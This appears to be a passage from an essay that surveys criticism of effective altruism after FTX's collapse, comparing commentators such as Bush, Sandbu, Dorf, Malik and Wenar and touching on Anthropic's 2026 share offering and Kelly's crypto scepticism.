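A similar argument broke out in 2026 over Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. It sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public on 19 November, the largest such offering on record according to the Associated Press. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, had warned in September that the sale would bring the movement billions of dollars, and listed Bankman-Fried first among the reasons to worry. Stock (2026) called it *Effective Altruism’s big payday* in UnHerd the day after the listing, and Jacob Davis complained in Jacobin that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Torres regards Anthropic as more or less an effective altruist organisation, but its president, Daniela Amodei, had told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. An important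 difference from Bankman-Fried's money is that this money comes from shares that the donors own and can sell on a public market, not from customers' deposits. If the share price falls, the donors will have less to give, but no depositor will lose money. The dependence on a single company is much the same, though, and groups that study the dangers of AI may find it awkward to criticise the firm that made their donors rich.

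Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who according to Davis joined its administrative staff. Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company in which the Future Fund had invested $1 million. The objection is to her working at Manifund in particular, because it handles other people's donations and her crime was fraud. Ellison received a two-year prison sentence, and most people would agree that someone in her position should be able to work again. It is not clear how Manifund has answered the objection.

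## How Kelly's case compares with other commentary

Commentators who thought FTX reflected badly on effective altruism variously blamed the movement's philosophy, its culture or incentives, or the power it gave to rich donors. Kelly's view of the movement is unknown, so only her work on crypto can be compared with theirs. But two of her colleagues at the Financial Times did write about effective altruism.

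### Two columns in the Financial Times

Stephen Bush's column appeared within a week of FTX's bankruptcy. *Press* (2022), the Church Times' round-up of the newspapers, called it the most "morally grown-up" article on the affair. Bush accepted that effective altruists were trying to do good, but he objected to their belief that moral choices can and should be reduced to spreadsheet calculations. He asked for "a little more focus on what we know works".

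Bush's advice is more about how donors spend money than how they earn it. It favours bednets, which researchers have tested in trials, over longtermist projects whose results may be impossible to check for decades. But a donor who paid only for bednets could still have stolen the money. The advice also relies on calculation, because charity evaluators find out what works largely by counting.

Martin Sandbu, the paper's economics commentator, went further into the philosophy at the end of 2023. He found it hard to dispute a modest version of effective altruism, which holds that people who give to charity should choose the most effective charities. But he thought even this version had awkward implications, such as that it would be wrong to fund research into a disease that killed a relative if treating it is very expensive. He also doubted that anyone could stop at the modest version, because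 someone who compares charities will soon have to compare careers, then human and animal suffering, and then weigh a small chance of saving trillions of future people.

An effective altruist who answered the article point by point argued that such questions take time away from acting, and that a person could spend a whole life working out the right thing to do and die before doing any of it. This is a sensible reason to stop deliberating at some point, but it doesn't help a person decide when.

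Sandbu's hardest question was how effective altruists could condemn Bankman-Fried on their own principles. If Bankman-Fried had judged that fraud offered a better expected outcome than honesty, who could say he was wrong and not just unlucky? Sandbu put this to Toby Ord, who insisted that there must be constraints but admitted that they are "not built into the philosophy". Singer's defence, that ends do sometimes justify means, does not supply those constraints either.

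The effective altruist answered that believing a gamble has a high expected value does not make it so, and that one of the largest frauds in history was a terrible gamble. This rebuts the suggestion of bad luck, since other people can check an estimate and find it wrong, but it doesn't resolve Ord's admission. A careful estimate might one day favour theft, and then only a moral constraint would forbid it. The effective altruist suspected a misunderstanding, and thought Ord might have been conceding the point only about a naive kind of utilitarianism.

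Sandbu also counted the boardroom dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 against the movement. A person familiar with the dispute had told him that effective altruist ideas played no part in it. If that was true, he thought, the movement had missed a chance to prevent great harm. The respondent objected that outsiders still knew little about what had happened. The dispute is a much weaker example than FTX, because Sandbu did not say what effective altruists should have done at OpenAI.

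### Blaming the philosophy

Michael Dorf, the law professor who thought Bankman-Fried's altruism was sincere, argued that the fraud followed from Bankman-Fried's beliefs. In *Maybe Sam Bankman-Fried Is an Altruist and a Crook* (2023), a column for the legal site Verdict, he wrote that on this view the lying and stealing were "a feature", and "the only bug was getting caught". Dorf reasoned that someone who thinks humanity's survival may depend on his trading firm's profits might not worry much about gambling with speculators' money.

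Dorf compared Bankman-Fried to Robin Hood, with crypto speculators as the rich and Democratic candidates and effective charities as the poor. He relied on Michael Lewis's book for evidence that Bankman-Fried was sincere, though he found Lewis credulous about the missing money. In the book, Bankman-Fried works late into the night and ignores the luxuries of his compound in the Bahamas. Even if that portrait is accurate, it shows only that he did not steal for comfort, since he might have stolen to save his firm or because he couldn't bear to lose.

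In his companion post, *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism*, Dorf criticized earning to give but not the whole movement. He wrote that trying to get the most from a charitable donation "has much to be said for it". He called earning to give "a pretty naked form of utilitarianism" and objected to it especially when the earning encourages people to burn fossil fuels to mine bitcoin. He also pointed out that Bankman-Fried's failure doesn't refute the strategy for those who already accept it, since they can hope that the next person will succeed. He was right, because a utilitarian can treat FTX as a disastrous miscalculation and keep the theory, and people who reject utilitarianism already had their reasons before FTX.

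David Morris's book on Bankman-Fried makes a broader accusation, tracing many of America's troubles to effective altruism. His targets include Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Bankman-Fried's parents, who are law professors. The reviewer in Lawfare accepted that the movement might have taken over Bankman-Fried's worldview, but concluded that Morris had not shown it to be the main influence on him. Dorf did not show this either, though he admitted that his account of how Bankman-Fried came to his beliefs was speculative.

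Leif Wenar also mocked FTX's lack of auditors in a *Wired* article, much of which is about the charities that effective altruists recommend. In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Schliesser (2024) discusses the article and a reply by Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol. One of Schliesser's readers quoted a scene in which Wenar asks a table of aid workers which charity saves the most lives. "None of them," says one, and the others laugh. The aid workers then describe corrupt officials, clueless charity bosses, and nights spent hoping that their projects do more good than harm.

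Pettigrew took Wenar to be claiming that the recommended charities do harm as well as good, and that nobody can be sure of the balance. He argued that neither is a reason to stop giving. Most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty, so a donor who helps only people nearby would "abandon some of the people suffering most". Schliesser agreed with much of this but thought Pettigrew had overlooked Wenar's claims that aid predictably benefits the people who make careers in it, and that it distorts local incentives and power in ways that hurt the very poor.

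Effective altruists were blunter. One reply to Wenar's *Open Letter to Young EAs* accused him of asking readers to imagine the harm that giving might do, but not the more likely harm of failing to give. It added that more children would probably die of malaria if he put people off donating. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique of Effective Altruism* argued that even if every claim in his article were true, it would show only that some charities have assorted faults.

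The replies are strong where Wenar lists side effects, because a charity that saves many lives and does some harm can still be well worth funding. They are weaker on local power, which is hard to measure and easy to leave out of the calculation. This part of Wenar's case has little to do with FTX, since bednets have the same side effects whether or not the money for them was stolen.

### Blaming culture and incentives

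Dylan Matthews of Vox and Gideon Lewis-Kraus of the New Yorker focused more on the movement's behavior than on its moral theory. Matthews blamed an immature culture that was too fond of risk. Lewis-Kraus wrote about complicity, and about the reasons people had for not looking closely at Bankman-Fried when they benefited from his money.

Their explanations require different remedies. If the problem was inexperience, proper finance staff and rules on conflicts of interest should fix most of it, and Effective Ventures has since strengthened its finance and legal teams. Better rules may not be enough if the problem was dependence on one donor, because the people applying them would still risk their own funding whenever they asked an awkward question.

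The timing of the warnings suggests that both played a part. When staff left Alameda in early 2018 and complained about Bankman-Fried, the firm was losing money and he was not yet a major donor. Fear of losing his donations therefore poorly explains why the movement's leaders did so little at the time. It better explains their inaction in 2022, when his foundation was paying for much of the movement's work and the old complaints could have prompted someone to check.

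Neither account depends on effective altruists having unusual beliefs, since a museum or university with a single rich patron could make the same mistakes. This makes both accounts easier to believe than Dorf's, but they explain only why people around Bankman-Fried trusted him, not why he took the money.

### Blaming the power of donors

Táíwò and Stein also saw the affair as typical of philanthropy. They feared that effective altruism would end up "like so many others", a charitable movement that serves the interests of its donors. Malik thought this was built into the movement's approach, which in his view favours individual giving over collective action and so "gives inordinate power to those with the biggest pockets".

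Malik's most striking evidence comes from MacAskill's writing on careers. MacAskill had suggested that speculating on wheat, even if it made prices more volatile and hurt poor people's livelihoods, might be "ethically preferable" to a job that paid less. Malik found it abhorrent to make poor people hungrier to have more money to feed them. MacAskill did rule out some careers as reprehensible, including contract killing and child trafficking, but Malik could not see why he would if the good done with the earnings outweighed the harm.

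The effective altruist who later answered Sandbu replied that Malik was attacking a position the movement had given up. MacAskill and the movement's main organisations had moved away from earning to give by 2015, and the philosopher Amia Srinivasan noted the change that year in an essay that Malik cites. The respondent also pointed out that Malik criticised being "merely" sensitive to numbers, when Singer had written that effective altruists "are sensitive to numbers".

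Both corrections are fair, and Malik should have said that the advice had changed. But Bankman-Fried received the advice as a student, before it changed, so the older version is the relevant one for explaining his career.

Malik also complained that effective altruists treat the symptoms of poverty and leave its causes alone. He quoted Singer's argument that where political change is unlikely, "our efforts are better spent elsewhere". Malik wrote that food banks meet an urgent need but do nothing about low wages and meagre benefits, and that many people see the case for both running them and campaigning to make them unnecessary. The effective altruist answered that critics tend to assume a workable reform is available. The movement does take on hard campaigns when a reform is important and neglected enough, as it has over the treatment of animals.

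John Broome, a philosopher who had advised both MacAskill and Ord, made a criticism similar to Sandbu's. He called effective altruists naive, said that their focus on philanthropy "gives cover to wealth", and wanted them to work on making governments behave properly. The respondent doubted his premise that inequality is growing, since the global wealth gap has probably narrowed over the past half-century. But Broome's criticism is hard to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding, because he had advised the founders.

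Schliesser offered historical evidence for the political view. South Korea was very poor half a century ago and became rich within a generation, and he was fairly confident that foreign charity was not among the main causes. In the nineteenth century, he wrote, the followers of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, campaigned for education, free trade and representative government. He thought effective altruists were also good at organising but had seldom tried to change institutions. He wondered whether this was because the movement recruits people who benefit from existing institutions.

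Someone with $1,000 to give away cannot learn from South Korea's success how to repeat it elsewhere. Political remedies can also do harm. In a comment on Schliesser's post, Chris Armstrong pointed out that Wenar had long wanted rich countries to stop buying natural resources from regimes that steal them, and that Wenar ignored extensive research on how such sanctions hurt the poor. Schliesser agreed that Wenar's proposal was not very helpful when judged by its consequences.

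### Criticism in 2026

Four years after the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried is still the usual example in commentary on effective altruism. Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about him and Caroline Ellison, on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Scharpf, a development economist who founded a company in Rwanda that makes menstrual pads from banana fibre, used the coincidence as the starting point for her Fortune article.

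Kelly accused Silicon Valley of claiming credit for other people's work. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee had pioneered randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, and Duflo and Banerjee helped found a research centre for such work at MIT in 2003, four years before GiveWell existed. The three economists shared a Nobel prize in 2019. The dates support her, but using economists' findings to direct donations is hardly misconduct. Silicon Valley is also an odd target, since much of the movement began in Oxford.

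Scharpf also accuses rich people of using effective altruism for "moral laundering", the charge in her headline. MacAskill had used the same image in his statement on FTX. Scharpf extends it to Anthropic, arguing that its founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their wealth does not excuse the dangers described in the company's prospectus. She says Bankman-Fried used the movement to justify his fraud, but adds no evidence about what he was thinking.

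Kelly's complaint about method is nearly the opposite of Malik's. He thinks effective altruists rely too much on numbers, while she thinks they have too little hard evidence behind their spreadsheets. Better trials would satisfy her but would not answer his objection. Bush is somewhere between them, since he distrusted spreadsheets but wanted donors to favour what they know works.

Scharpf's article is about wealth and reputation, and it leaves out the arguments about expected value and stolen deposits that Sandbu and Dorf discussed at length. In the same season, Jacobin criticized where the movement's money goes. These criticisms would hold without Bankman-Fried because they apply to any rich donor.

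### Where Kelly's scepticism fits

Kelly publicly doubted crypto before FTX failed. The first episode of her Financial Times podcast series, *A sceptic's guide to crypto*, came out on 21 August 2022, less than three months before the bankruptcy and while the Future Fund was still making grants. In it, she examined what had caused the boom in digital assets and the crash that followed. Her guests included Michael Saylor, a big investor in bitcoin, and Jackson Palmer, who helped to create the cryptocurrency Dogecoin. The episode's description mentions neither Bankman-Fried nor effective altruism, so the episode is evidence that she distrusted the industry early, but not that she warned about him.

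Most of the movement's critics treat crypto as background. Táíwò and Stein say that the affair raises "familiar questions" about crypto's reliability and regulation, then turn to philanthropy. Dorf mentions the fuel burned to mine bitcoin and the libertarians who admire it. A crypto sceptic could instead explain much of the collapse by FTX's hidden accounts and the token it had created, without invoking moral philosophy. The founders of Terra and Celsius, two crypto ventures that failed earlier in 2022, pleaded guilty to fraud, and neither had built his reputation on effective altruism.

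An explanation of that kind would fit Kelly's record, but it is not known whether she has offered it. It would also leave open why people who had devoted their careers to careful giving trusted Bankman-Fried, the question that interested Matthews and Lewis-Kraus. Kelly writes for the same newspaper as Bush and Sandbu and shares a distrust of crypto with several of the others, but there is no evidence that she influenced any of them. The lack of a published reply to her from effective altruists is not informative, because the replies to Sandbu and Malik came from one person, who did not claim to speak for the movement and complained in both that it hardly ever answers such articles.
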